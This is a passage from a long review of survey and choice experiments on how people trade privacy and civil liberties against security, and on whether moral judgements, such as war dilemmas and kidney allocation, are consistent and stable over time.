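| When police may watch customers continuously | Never | Only with a warrant +0.153; without one in a declared emergency −0.321; without one at any time −1.059 |
| Services to protect privacy | None | Advice on anonymity +0.763; warnings about websites +0.779; hiding the customer's activity from others +0.819 |

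Requiring a warrant made surveillance much more acceptable. If two providers were otherwise identical, the model implies that about 54% of people who chose between them would prefer one that allowed surveillance with a warrant to one that never allowed it. Only 26% would prefer one that allowed it at any time without a warrant to one that never allowed it. About 59% would choose a provider that stored everything but required a warrant over one that stored nothing but let the police watch at any time, because the first has a total weight of −0.847 + 0.153 = −0.694 and the second has a weight of −1.059.

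That preference for surveillance with a warrant over no surveillance seems odd at first, because none of the six features was a benefit to public safety. Potoglou and colleagues infer that people recognised that surveillance could help the police tackle crime. This is probably right, but it means respondents had to imagine the benefit themselves, and what they imagined may have ranged from the police catching a terrorist to the police finding nothing. The weights therefore rank the intrusions by how much people dislike them, but don't show how much safety anyone would demand in return.

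The experiment is also a poor basis for putting a price on privacy, although it varied the monthly bill from a three-euro discount to a one-euro surcharge. People disliked paying more. But Potoglou and colleagues say both that respondents preferred providers that offered discounts and that they placed a negative value on the discount. The researchers suggest that the discounts may have been too small to persuade people to disclose their data.

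### Where Europeans differed

Preferences were fairly similar across the EU, with a few exceptions. Finns were more opposed to storage than other Europeans, and the Irish were especially opposed to storing all activity. Bulgarians and Latvians preferred a provider that kept records of websites and locations to one that kept nothing. Lithuanians liked a record of websites best and were about as willing to accept a provider that stored everything as one that stored nothing.

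Potoglou and colleagues suggest that a history of pervasive state surveillance may explain why some central and eastern Europeans accepted more storage. However, Lithuanians were also more opposed to surveillance without a warrant. Their weight for allowing it at any time was −1.059 − 1.061 = −2.120, twice the European average. If living under surveillance had accustomed people to it, they should have objected less. Perhaps they saw a company's records as fairly harmless but had good reason to fear police acting without a court's approval.

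Survey method may also explain some of the differences. Interviewers visited people at home in Bulgaria, Latvia and Lithuania, while people in Finland and Ireland answered online. The researchers allowed for different amounts of noise in each country and each type of survey, so their comparison does not mistake careless answers for weak preferences. But an interviewer's presence could also change which answers people give, for example by making them reluctant to seem secretive. PACT used both methods only in Germany and Italy, so those are the only countries where it could directly separate the effect of survey method from that of country.

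### What Americans wanted in return

In *Trade-offs between civil liberties and national security*, Finkelstein, Mansfield and colleagues (2017) did specify the gain in safety. They asked a national sample of Americans to choose between sets of counterterrorism policies that came with different risks of an attack like that of 11 September. Each set also had a cost in money. The data came from a 2010 survey for the Department of Homeland Security, according to *Study*, a news release from RTI International, the research institute that ran the survey.

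Liberals, moderates and conservatives were all willing to give up some civil liberties for a lower risk of an attack, but losing them mattered more to liberals than to conservatives. Liberals also saw less danger of an attack and were more likely to think the policies would not work and the government would abuse them. As in the 2007 telephone survey, the gap could therefore be partly a disagreement about facts. Someone who doubts a policy will reduce the risk as much as promised will want a larger promised reduction before accepting it.

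For an earlier report, which involved some of the same researchers, RTI International surveyed more than 1,500 Americans about taxes, government access to personal information, profiling, jailing suspects without trial, and harsh interrogation. On average, people would accept unlimited government access to personal information if it prevented at least 979 deaths from terrorism in the United States over ten years. Conservatives would accept it if it prevented about 286. To accept unlimited access instead of none, the average person wanted about $3,000 less in taxes over the same period, and conservatives wanted $714 less.

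If both sets of figures compare the same policies, dividing the dollars by the deaths prevented gives the amount of money people treated as equal to preventing one death. The average was about $3.06 ($3,000 / 979), and for conservatives it was about $2.50 ($714 / 286). So conservatives valued preventing a death at nearly the average rate. They required less in return for unlimited access mainly because the access itself bothered them less.

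Taking these numbers literally would be a mistake. Even if each answer stood for a whole household, $3 from each of America's roughly 117 million households comes to more than $350 million per death prevented. Government agencies at the time typically valued preventing a death at less than $10 million. The harm terrorism does beyond the deaths it causes could explain some of the difference, but people may also have given little thought to a tax they would never have to pay. Brent Rowe, one of the researchers, advised caution about the specific numbers but said they indicated how strongly people felt about each policy.

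On particular policies, as in PACT, most people wanted something between a ban and unrestricted use. They favoured access to personal information with a judge's approval, and jailing suspects without trial for no more than six months. But about a third thought harsh interrogation of suspected terrorists was unacceptable under any circumstances, even when the suspects were not singled out as foreigners. Half of liberals said it should never be allowed against American citizens, compared with 34% of moderates and 23% of conservatives.

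The random utility model does not fit people who really mean "never", as Waldron does about torture. It will still produce a finite weight for a group that includes them, and a researcher could use that weight to calculate how many lives saved would make torture acceptable to the average person. That number would not describe the views of the people who object most.

### Who receives the data, and for what purpose

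In a vignette experiment, people rate short descriptions of situations whose details vary at random, instead of choosing between two options. *Understanding public acceptance of data collection by intelligence services in the Netherlands* (Oomens, van Wegberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that Helen Nissenbaum, who proposed the theory of contextual integrity, and the business ethicist Kirsten Martin used such vignettes and found in 2016 that how sensitive the same information seems depends strongly on the setting. This is evidence against ranking types of data by sensitivity without saying who will receive them and why.

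Oomens and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Jessica Vitak and colleagues, in which Dutch people were less worried about data collection by law enforcement than by online data brokers or local government agencies. They were also less worried when the aim was to fight terrorism than when it was, for example, to reduce binge drinking. People who only wanted to disclose as little as possible would not make these distinctions. A data broker and a police force can do very different things with the same records.

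Oomens and colleagues ran their own experiment in February 2024. The recipient was always the AIVD, the Dutch domestic intelligence service, while six other details varied. That gave 2,304 possible situations, from which they selected 120. Each of 1,423 people rated six of these on a scale from 1 (very unacceptable) to 7 (very acceptable). In one situation, there were signs that somebody was planning a terrorist attack on a Dutch target, so the AIVD systematically collected information about a few residents, requested air passenger data from another organisation, and kept everything it received.

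For each detail, the table's second column gives the level with the highest rating, and the third shows how many points the rating dropped when the situation had a different level.

| Detail | Most acceptable level | Drop for other levels |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Terrorist attack | Attack on the electricity network 0.44; theft of trade secrets 0.72; disinformation 0.77 |
| Whose data | A few people living outside the EU | A few Dutch residents 0.08; thousands outside the EU 0.28; thousands of Dutch residents 0.44 |
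| What the AIVD keeps | Only useful data | Everything 0.33 |
| How it gets the data | From a foreign intelligence service | Request to another organisation 0.10; internet wiretap 0.12; hacking 0.16; no clear difference for informants or searching the internet |
| How long it collects | Once | For three months 0.07; systematically 0.08 |
| Type of data | Air passenger data | No clear difference for contacts, conversations or internet traffic |

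The purpose of the collection mattered most. Taking data from thousands of Dutch residents and keeping all of it lowered the rating by 0.77 points (0.44 + 0.33), compared with taking data from a few foreigners and keeping only what was useful. Replacing terrorism with disinformation lowered it by the same amount, so people judged a broad operation against terrorism about as acceptable as a narrow one against disinformation. This could be context dependence, since a bomb is more dangerous than a false story. Some people may also have doubted that an intelligence service should police disinformation at all, because it might interfere with free speech.

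The type of data made little difference on average, as in Pew's experiment, but it affected which sources people found most acceptable. An informant was the most acceptable source for contacts and conversations, and the least acceptable for internet traffic. The theory of contextual integrity predicts such differences, because people may expect an informant to pass on what somebody said but not to have a log of their browsing. These effects were small, however, and Oomens and colleagues advise caution about them.

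The average rating was 5.19, on the acceptable side of the midpoint. Even the combination of all the least popular details has a predicted rating of about 4.35, slightly above neutral. Oomens and colleagues suggest that people resist surveillance less when they can see what it is for, but they did not test this by comparing these ratings with answers to an abstract question in the same survey. Their participants had read that the AIVD prevents terrorist attacks, must obey the law and has independent supervisors. The sample also overrepresented older people, who tended to be more accepting, and the Dutch trust their institutions more than people in many other countries do.

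Ratings depended more on the person than on the situation. The six details explained only 6.3% of the variation in ratings, while people's attitudes explained 13%. In the full model, details, attitudes and demographics together explained 20.8%. A further 33% came from some people tending to give higher ratings than others, for reasons the model didn't capture. The remaining 46% will be partly personal reactions to particular combinations of details and partly random error.

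Ratings rose by 0.38 points for each one-point increase in trust in the AIVD's competence, measured on a five-point scale. This fits earlier evidence that people accept surveillance mainly when they expect it to work. Trust in the AIVD's supervisors had no clear effect. This may not contradict other studies in which courts and warrants were important, because none of the situations here varied the supervision. People may consider a supervisor essential but not rate an operation any higher for having one if they already assume it does.

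In the five-point answers about privacy, people who worried about the privacy of others gave lower ratings, but surprisingly, worrying about their own privacy made no clear difference. Participants may not have thought the AIVD would be interested in them. If so, their answers are largely judgements about what the state should be allowed to do to other people, rather than about how much of their own liberty they would trade for their own safety.

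### After an attack

Most of the Dutch situations involved a danger the authorities hoped to prevent. In *When enough is enough*, Schlesinger (2024) asked Americans how the government should respond after an attack. Participants completed up to five rounds in early 2022, choosing which government responses they preferred and saying which they considered justified. Features of both the attack and the response varied randomly in each round.

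People generally preferred restrained measures, including monitoring, which affects the public less directly, and responses that showed a commitment to democratic principles and institutions. The number of deaths and a religious motive for the attack could both change these preferences. The death toll is relevant to choosing a response, but the effect of religion raises a suspicion of prejudice, as it did in Piazza's experiment on detaining suspects. The German experiment found no effect of the attackers' motives, but it covered only the monitoring of communications, so Germans and Americans were not judging the same measures.

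Schlesinger assumes that the findings can extend to other democracies, with some limitations. The PACT results are a reason for caution, since even people in neighbouring countries with similar political systems sometimes had different preferences.

### Minorities and missing features

An average weight can be negative even when most people prefer the feature it measures, other things being equal. Imagine 100 people choosing between two security measures. Each measure is randomly assigned, with even odds, to allow or forbid ethnic profiling and to be cheap or expensive. Sixty people always choose the cheaper measure, and prefer profiling only when the costs are equal. The other forty always avoid profiling, and consider cost only when the measures have the same profiling policy. Allowing profiling raises a measure's chance of selection by 25 percentage points among the sixty and lowers it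 by 50 among the forty, so the average marginal component effect is 0.6 × 25 − 0.4 × 50 = −5 points.

Sixty people out of a hundred would vote for profiling if nothing else were at stake, and the other forty would accept almost anything else to avoid it. A newspaper might still report that the public was mildly against profiling, because the average combines how many people hold a view with how much it matters to them. We therefore can't tell from the average which side has the majority, or whether the people who object are the ones the police would stop.

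The economists Viscusi and Zeckhauser surveyed people about airline passenger screening and found that support for profiling rose when it substantially reduced delays for other passengers. Nonwhite respondents were more reluctant to support it. A single exchange rate between fairness and time would treat the minutes saved by one group as compensation for the suspicion placed on another, which is the kind of exchange Waldron objected to. Researchers can estimate separate weights for each group, but only if they ask about the characteristic that divides people and have enough respondents in each group.

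The researcher also decides which features people can consider. None of the major experiments above varied how often a measure would wrongly flag innocent people, although this could matter a great deal to anyone who expects to be flagged. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) describes a national survey in Finland that gave people a number of false alarms from the automated screening of travellers and asked whether they would put identifying criminal threats or protecting innocent passengers' privacy first.

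Adding a feature to a choice experiment can change how people judge an option as a whole, and perhaps also the weights they give to its other features. In a 2020 study that Oomens and colleagues cite, Martin and Nissenbaum found that people judged surveillance more acceptable when the description did not say how long it lasted than when it gave any duration, even a few minutes. Respondents who were given no duration presumably either did not think about it or assumed it was very brief.

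It is therefore risky to use the weights to predict reactions to something new. If the rail experiment had included only ordinary cameras, its results would not have shown that Swedes, unlike most other Europeans, preferred cameras that recognise faces. The same problem arises in conjoint experiments on simulated respondents (language models instructed to answer as particular people would), which a later section examines. Even for features that people did see, the estimates describe hypothetical choices. PACT's respondents did not have to live with the provider they picked, and the choices made in the American surveys did not change respondents' safety or freedom.

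## Tests of whether moral compromises are consistent with one another

Most of the models in the previous section estimate their weights by pooling many people's choices. The resulting exchange rate can look sensible even if each person's choices contradict one another. Economists have a test that checks whether a single person's choices are consistent.

Suppose Clara is comparing three surveillance measures, A, B and C, which do different things. Their only drawback is how long the government stores everyone's records, and she always prefers a shorter period. When A and B both need six months of storage, she picks A. When B and C both need six months, she picks B. These choices imply that, at six months each, she considers A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, and so A at least as good as C. She should therefore prefer A with five months to C with six. If she picks C instead,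 she contradicts her earlier choices.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) forbids such loops, however many choices they involve. Clara's last choice breaks the rule only because A needed fewer than six months. If A had also needed six, she might have considered all three measures equally good and picked one arbitrarily.

If a person's choices contain no such loop, one stable ranking of the options could have produced them all, with each chosen option ranked at least as high as everything the person turned down for it. A loop rules out any such ranking, because some option would have to rank above itself. But passing the test doesn't prove that the person had a ranking in mind, or that the ranking is a good one.

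### The war dilemma

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues applied this test to moral judgements in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (2022). In 2016, they asked 1,745 American adults to imagine a war between two foreign countries, A and B. B's rulers had started the war, and A was certain to win. A could keep fighting with conventional weapons, which would kill soldiers on both sides, or bomb B's cities, which would kill civilians but make B surrender sooner. It could also do some of each. Participants chose the combination of deaths that felt morally right to them.

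In one scenario, 6 million soldiers would die if A did not bomb at all, and killing 4 million civilians would save all of them, or 1.5 soldiers for each civilian killed. Participants could choose either extreme or one of three compromises, such as 2 million dead civilians and 3 million dead soldiers. Across the 21 scenarios, the number of soldiers saved for each civilian killed ranged from 1.17 to 7. Six scenarios offered only the two extremes. Everyone answered all 21 scenarios twice, with different information each time about who had been willing to take part in the war.

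About 71% of participants chose a compromise at least once. These participants chose a compromise 58% of the time when one was available, too often for accidental choices to explain.

David's choices in two scenarios listed by Guzmán and colleagues contradict each other. In the first, he spares 1 million civilians and saves 3 million soldiers, although he could have saved 2 million of each. This implies that he considers the outcome he chose at least as good as saving 2 million of each. In the second, he saves 2 million of each, although he could have spared 1 million civilians and saved 4 million soldiers. The outcome he rejects here is plainly better than the one he chose in the first scenario, because it spares as many civilians and saves 1 million more soldiers.

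A person could commit up to 152 violations in one set of 21 scenarios. The table compares real and simulated participants in the version where the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts.

| Who answered | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who chose compromises | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated: random answers | About 0% | 1% | 61 |
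| Simulated: each answer copied from a randomly chosen participant | About 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulated: a consistent person who makes one random slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |

The simulated people in the fourth row are a more demanding comparison than random choice. They respond to the rate of exchange as the real group did on average, but they have no ranking of their own and constantly contradict themselves. The real participants' consistency must therefore have come from something within each person. The second row matters because anyone who always spares every civilian, or always saves every soldier, passes automatically. People who compromised could easily have failed, but most committed no violations. If many participants had found the options incommensurable, as Ben did, their choices would probably have been less consistent.

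The sample may be more consistent than the general public, since Guzmán and colleagues kept only people who passed two attention checks and a language question. The researchers also had to assume that people prefer to save more of one group when the other group is no worse off, because otherwise someone who considered every outcome equally good could choose anything without contradiction. They also assumed that people require at least as many saved soldiers for each further civilian death as for the last. A person who fails the test may simply not share these views.

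### Rules of thumb and relevant facts

Guzmán and colleagues conclude that people have a moral trade-off system, which unconsciously weighs competing values and picks the option that feels most right. They say that no inflexible rule could produce compromises that respect GARP. But someone who always picked the middle option, and always leaned towards the same group when there were two middle options, would never violate GARP in these 21 scenarios. The preference for 15 days of camera footage in the rail experiment may have come from a similar rule.

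This rule can't explain the results as a whole, because participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. Guzmán and colleagues fitted a formula to the average answers. Rounding one of its parameters to two, it becomes

*v* = √(*αc*) + √((1 − *α*)*s*)

where *c* is the number of civilians spared, *s* the number of soldiers saved, *α* the weight on civilians, and *v* how right the outcome feels. If each civilian death saves *r* soldiers, the best choice is to save a share of the soldiers equal to

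(1 − *α*)*r* / ((1 − *α*)*r* + *α*)

The estimated weight on civilians was 0.61 when neither group had been willing. With that weight, the formula implies saving about 43% of the soldiers at the lowest rate of exchange and 82% at the highest, whereas someone who always chose the middle would save about half at every rate. These figures describe only the average, so some participants may still have always chosen the middle.

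The weights also changed with the facts. The weight on civilians dropped to 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war, and rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. At a rate of two soldiers per civilian, the share of soldiers saved would be about two thirds in the first case and one third in the second. Most people consider it worse to kill someone who opposed a war than someone who chose to take part, so these changes show that the answers depended on context, not that they were unstable. Individuals were also fairly systematic, in that 69% of participants never changed their answers in the wrong direction in any scenario, for example by choosing to kill more civilians when the civilians had opposed the war than when they had supported it.

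### Greene's objection

The experiment was also meant to test psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review, explains that Greene attributes judgements about rights and duties mainly to quick emotional responses, and judgements about the greater good to deliberate reasoning. His theory grew out of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. Most people would divert it onto a track where it kills one worker, but they tend to reject pushing a man in front of it to save the five. On Greene's account, the thought of pushing him triggers an emotional response that competes with reasoning about how many lives would be saved.

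In 2012, Greene and Fiery Cushman suggested that such an alarm works as an absolute demand, which people cannot weigh against other considerations. They said this was speculative and called for a test. Guzmán and colleagues reasoned that if Greene and Cushman were right, people in the war dilemma would switch between sparing all the civilians and saving all the soldiers, and would compromise only by mistake.

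Greene's main point in his reply, a letter titled *The dual-process theory of moral judgment …* (2023), was that the theory leaves room for compromises. According to his critics, he also argued that the theory allows people to respond to incentives, and cited earlier work in which people combine their emotional aversion with an assessment of the consequences.

In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that he had not addressed their central finding that people's compromises were consistent with one another. The simulated participants, with a median of 45 violations, showed that responding to incentives isn't enough to produce this consistency. They added that the work Greene cited had tested only how acceptable people found extreme options. That work did not specify how many civilians someone would sacrifice, or explain why that person's choices would be consistent.

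The results are strong evidence that at least the people who compromised did not follow an absolute prohibition on killing civilians, but much weaker evidence against the idea that emotion and calculation both contribute to their choices. If someone weighed their horror at bombing civilians against the number of soldiers saved, and gave each the same weight every time, their choices would fit a single ranking and pass the test. Greene's theory could be consistent with the result, but he would need to explain why the weights stay the same.

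The original paper also argues that people could not have stayed consistent through conscious reasoning, because they would have had to keep track of up to 435 comparisons. That would be true of someone who checked each new answer against all the old ones, but someone who deliberately followed a simple rule, such as taking the middle option, would not need to remember earlier answers.

### Sacred values and taboo trade-offs

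Some people refuse to weigh certain values against others. *Omission and Compromise*, a study of political groups in Italy, defines a sacred value as one that people treat as having infinite or transcendental meaning, which rules out comparing or exchanging it. Sacred values need not be religious, and can include human life, rights or a flag. *The price of your soul* notes that people particularly resist exchanging these values for money.

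The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how people react when somebody proposes such an exchange. In experiments that he and his colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could either pay for a transplant to save a young boy or keep the money for the hospital's other needs. Participants were outraged if he kept the money. Even when he saved the boy, they thought less of him if he had taken a long time to decide. In another version, where he could save only one of two boys who needed the transplant, they thought better of him if he took a long time.

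Tetlock calls a choice between something sacred and something ordinary a taboo trade-off, and a choice between two sacred things a tragic trade-off. People find tragic trade-offs painful but legitimate, so describing a taboo trade-off as a tragic one can make it more acceptable. Tetlock's team found that some opponents of a market in human organs objected less when asked to suppose that it was the only way to save certain lives and that the poor would receive help.

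A question used in *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs* states that many patients die waiting for a kidney and that legal sales would end the shortage, but that most of the sellers would be poor. A person who hears only that someone wants to sell a kidney may think of it as putting a price on the human body. Someone who reads the full question also has to consider the patients who would otherwise die.

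Whether exchanging liberty for security is taboo or tragic depends on what people get in return. The choice is tragic when a search power would save lives, because many people hold both liberty and life sacred and can weigh one against the other without feeling that they have sold something. It is taboo when a government drops court approval because judges are expensive, since that exchanges a right for money. The airline survey that set ethnic profiling against shorter delays came close to a taboo trade-off, as did the American survey that set privacy against lower taxes. Officials therefore have a reason to defend a new power by citing the lives it might save, even when its main benefit is convenience.

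Describing the benefit as lives saved will not persuade everyone. Some people in the same American survey rejected harsh interrogation under any circumstances. For them, refusing is closer to a fixed rule than to one side of a tragic choice.

When people change their answer after hearing a new description, it is a framing effect only if the description gave them no new relevant facts. Replacing "cutting costs" with "protecting families" adds no such fact, whereas telling people that the money saved on judges would pay for ambulances does.

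A GARP test cannot show whether a person holds a value sacred. A participant who spares every civilian in all 21 scenarios passes, whether they consider the prohibition on sacrificing civilians absolute or just give civilians a very high weight. Participants could save at most seven soldiers per civilian sacrificed, and the two kinds of people might choose differently only if the ratio were a thousand to one.

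### Choosing between moral foundations

A different kind of experiment makes people choose directly between broad moral values. According to moral foundations theory, moral intuitions draw on at least five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Researchers usually measure these with a questionnaire, which lets people rate all five highly. In *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes*, Ahluwalia‐McMeddes, Moore and colleagues (2024) instead made people choose quickly between two concerns at a time. For example, someone might have to say whether it is worse to cheat to get ahead or to do something disgusting.

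In their largest study, with 700 British adults, people who chose fairness more often tended to be less conservative (a correlation of −0.47) and less supportive of authoritarianism and of hierarchy between groups. People who chose authority more often tended to be more conservative (a correlation of 0.39).

Only the fairness results support the researchers' conclusion that the task outperforms the questionnaire. Political orientation and the two related attitudes together explained 39% of the variation in fairness scores on the task, compared with 30% on the questionnaire. For the other four foundations, they explained more of the variation on the questionnaire. For purity, they explained 48% on the questionnaire and 17% on the task. The researchers also cite overall fit statistics that strongly favour the task, but comparing these directly is misleading because they depend on the scale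 of the scores, which ran from 0 to 1 on the task and from 0 to 5 on the questionnaire.

In a forced-choice task, choosing authority more often means choosing something else less often, so a person who cares about fairness as much as anyone may get a low fairness score because they care even more about authority. The task also involves no quantities, so it can show that someone tends to put authority before fairness, but not how much unfairness they would accept for a given gain in order, which is what we would need to know about a surveillance law.

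### One sitting and one subject

Participants in the war experiment answered all 42 questions in about fifteen minutes. Their answers may have been consistent because they settled on a view early and stuck to it. Guzmán and colleagues think the mind builds a ranking for the situation at hand and discards it afterwards. This fits Slovic's view that people construct preferences as they answer, provided they can construct a preference and keep using it for the rest of the session. Ahluwalia‐McMeddes and colleagues likewise leave the stability of their scores over time to future research.

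A consistent ranking on one subject is also weak evidence of a consistent ranking on another. Someone who knows how many soldiers would have to be saved to justify a civilian's death may never have thought about how many attacks a law would have to prevent to justify storing everybody's call records. To test whether people rank those options consistently, researchers could vary the months of storage needed to prevent each attack, as the war experiment varied the number of soldiers saved for each civilian death.

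Even that would not show whether people keep the same ranking from one month to the next. If David spared every civilian in all 21 scenarios in March and none in April, he would pass the test both times. The contradiction would appear only if someone compared the two sets of answers.

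## What happens when people answer the same moral question again

To find out how often people contradict their earlier judgements, researchers have to ask them the same questions again when nothing relevant has changed.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people to judge the same six dilemmas three times, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, killing one person would save five, and participants rated the action from 1 (definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not). The researchers changed the characters' names each week so that people would be less likely to recognise the stories. Of the 461 people who started, nearly all of them British, 288 completed two rounds and passed the attention checks, and 241 completed all three.

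In the table, a reversal means that someone moved from one side of the scale's midpoint to the other.

| Dilemma | Correlation, rounds 1 and 2 | Reversals | Correlation, rounds 2 and 3 | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert poisonous gas towards one worker | 0.55 | 20% | 0.65 | 16% |
| Lure a shark towards one swimmer | 0.62 | 16% | 0.68 | 17% |
| Kill a fellow hostage so that the rest can escape | 0.66 | 16% | 0.74 | 15% |
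| Smother a crying baby to hide from soldiers | 0.74 | 12% | 0.77 | 10% |
| Push a man off a bridge to stop a railway car | 0.72 | 10% | 0.85 | 7% |
| Kill a patient for his organs | 0.61 | 8% | 0.69 | 6% |
| Average | 0.66 | 14% | 0.74 | 12% |

About half the ratings changed between the first two rounds, and one verdict in seven reversed. Most reversals were more than small shifts across the midpoint. The average reversal was 3.6 points, on a scale where the largest possible change is six.

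The organ dilemma had the fewest reversals but one of the weakest correlations. Presumably most people firmly rejected the killing both times. A correlation measures whether people keep their positions relative to one another, so when nearly everyone agrees, a few changed answers can weaken it greatly.

The reversals were spread widely across participants rather than coming mostly from a small group of erratic people. If everyone had had the same 14% chance of reversing each of the six verdicts, about 40% would have reversed none (0.86⁶). In fact, 46% reversed none, so a few people may have been unusually steady. Only about 5% reversed three or more.

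### Whether people changed their minds for a reason

Some participants could have thought about a dilemma during the week and reached a better view, which would be a reasonable change rather than instability. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of such changes in three ways.

They expected people who reflect more to change more often. But a measure of open-minded thinking did not predict reversals. A test of whether people check their first intuition and a scale of how much they enjoy hard thinking had only weak effects, in opposite directions. (The second of these was a poor measure here, because its items barely agreed with one another.)

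About 47% of participants said they had thought about the dilemmas outside the study or discussed them with someone, and 16% of all participants said they had changed their mind as a result. That 16% made 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds, only slightly more than their share of the sample. But people often misjudge why they changed an answer, so these reports are weak evidence about whether thinking or talking about the dilemmas caused the reversals.

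The most informative test was whether changed verdicts lasted, because a change of mind for good reasons normally should. The odds of reversing a verdict between the second and third rounds were about five times as high if the person had reversed it between the first and second. This result alone does not rule out reflection, since someone torn over a dilemma may be more likely both to reconsider it and to waver.

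*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), a thesis based on the same data, gives a more useful figure because it seems to take account of the direction of each change. A one-point change in one interval went with a change of 0.39 points in the opposite direction in the other (−0.39). If each rating were a fixed view plus fresh random error, the expected figure would be −0.5, because an error that makes the second rating too high increases the first change and reduces the next one by the same amount. If people instead changed their views permanently and in unpredictable directions, and rated without error, it would be zero. If both kinds of change occur, the share of the variation in changes that comes from error is twice the size of the figure, here 2 × 0.39, or about 78%.

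On these assumptions, roughly four fifths of the movement was temporary, but calling it error does not explain what caused it. A bad mood would produce the same pattern. So would answering from whichever considerations happen to come to mind, which is how Zaller and Feldman think people answer.

Longer intervals do not seem to produce many more reversals. Rehren also analysed the answers of 127 people who had judged general moral statements from the questionnaire on moral foundations. After two and a half years, 13% to 20% of verdicts had reversed, depending on the foundation, and 10% to 15% reversed over the following year. For the dilemmas, 14% of verdicts reversed in about a week. If most reversals came from gradual changes in people's values, far more should have occurred over years than over days. The comparison is rough because the people and questions differed, but it also suggests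 that most reversals are temporary.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong think these changing answers are a problem for moral philosophers, who often test theories against verdicts on particular cases. Two opposite verdicts on the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be right, and the verdicts themselves don't show which one is wrong. A philosopher could get around the wavering by using the verdict a person gives most often, but that verdict can also be wrong.

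### Why totals are steadier than single answers

The psychologists Luke and Gawronski found greater stability when they summed each participant's scores over many dilemmas. These totals correlated above 0.8 with the same participants' totals a month later. The weaker correlations for single dilemmas are consistent with this, because errors in different answers tend to cancel out in a total.

Suppose that each answer is the sum of three independent parts: a general leaning for or against sacrificing one person to save several, a lasting reaction to the particular dilemma, and random error. If these have variances *g*, *d* and *e*, the correlation between a total over *k* dilemmas and the same total on a later occasion is

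(*kg* + *d*) / (*kg* + *d* + *e*)

If *g* = 0.30, *d* = 0.36 and *e* = 0.34, values chosen to give a single answer a retest correlation of 0.66, the retest correlation is 0.86 for a total over six dilemmas and 0.95 for a total over twenty, even though the individual answers are no more stable.

Adding answers together raises the correlation only if the answers have something in common. With no general leaning (*g* = 0 and *d* = 0.66), the correlation stays at 0.66 however many dilemmas go into the total. A high correlation for totals is therefore evidence that people differ reliably in their general outlook, but it does not mean that someone will give the same verdict on a particular dilemma, such as the one about poisonous gas, next week.

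Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that their correlation of 0.66 matches an earlier one from Helzer and colleagues, but the match is partly a coincidence because the two figures were calculated differently. Helzer's team averaged each person's yes-or-no answers to five dilemmas before calculating the correlation, while the newer figure is an average of correlations for single ratings.

A person's total score across many surveillance questions could likewise reflect their general attitude well but predict their opinion of a single law poorly. The nine-question score in the American panel after 11 September was such a total.

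### Ten sessions of kidney allocation

Asking a question two or three times can show that a person's answer changed, but it takes more rounds to show which answer they usually give. Boerstler and colleagues therefore asked people up to ten times in two weeks which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs appeared in every session, once each in the first study and twice each in the second. The side each patient appeared on and the order of their details varied, which made the repetition harder to notice.

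Three of the repeated pairs were meant to be easy. In one, the first patient would gain twenty years of life, would be able to work thirty hours a week and had one elderly dependant. The second patient would gain ten years, could not work, had no elderly dependants and was much heavier. Nearly everyone chose the first patient. The other three pairs were meant to divide people. For example, one patient would gain five more years of life and had an extra dependant, while the other had waited two years longer and could work more.

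Response stability is the share of repetitions on which a person gave their own most frequent answer. In the second study, it averaged 99.0% to 99.6% on the easy pairs and 85.8% to 87.9% on the contested ones. In the first study, only one of the pairs meant to be contested divided people, and stability on it was 89.7%. Stability was 94% to 95% on the other two, where most people agreed.

Participants varied widely around these averages. On contested pairs, some always chose the same patient, while others split their answers evenly between the two. Only five people in the second study chose the same patient every time in each of the six pairs.

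The samples were also small. The researchers recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second, but analysed only 19 and 52 because the rest gave fewer than half the requested answers. Careless people may have been more likely to drop out, and if so, true stability would be lower than reported. The measure also overstates the stability of people who waver. Someone who answered a question twenty times by tossing a coin would usually get one side more often than the other by chance, and would appear about 59% stable on average, not 50%.

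Haste and slips do not explain the instability. In the second study, participants saw a confirmation window after each choice, and they went back to change fewer than 2% of their answers on the repeated pairs. People also took longer when they departed from their usual answer (13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 on one contested pair). Having many details to compare is not enough to explain the instability either, because one easy pair differed on all five details, as the contested pairs did, and had 99% stability.

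Close calls better explain why people change their answers. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to years of life, waiting time and the other details, then used those weights to calculate a priority score for each patient. On the contested pairs, people whose scores for the two patients were further apart gave more stable answers (a correlation of 0.43). This fits the random utility model used in choice experiments, in which a small error can change a choice only when the options are nearly equal.

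The test is slightly circular, though, because the researchers estimated each person's weights from all of their answers, including those to the repeated pairs. If someone kept switching between two patients, the estimated scores for those patients would move closer together, and the method would classify the pair as a close call.

A person who finds a choice close may slightly prefer one option but sometimes pick the other by mistake, or may be indifferent. Or, like Ben with his two data-storage policies, they may think that neither option is better without thinking them equal. The researchers point out that indifference can be part of a stable way of deciding, but that the patients do care about the outcome.

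### Whether people changed their rule between sessions

The remaining pairs varied from session to session, so Boerstler and colleagues couldn't directly compare a person's answers to them. Instead, they trained a separate statistical model on each person's answers in each session. They used each model to predict a choice for every possible pair of patients, then measured how often the predictions from two models of the same person matched. If the models of someone's Monday and Thursday answers predicted the same choice for 80 out of 100 pairs, their agreement was 80%.

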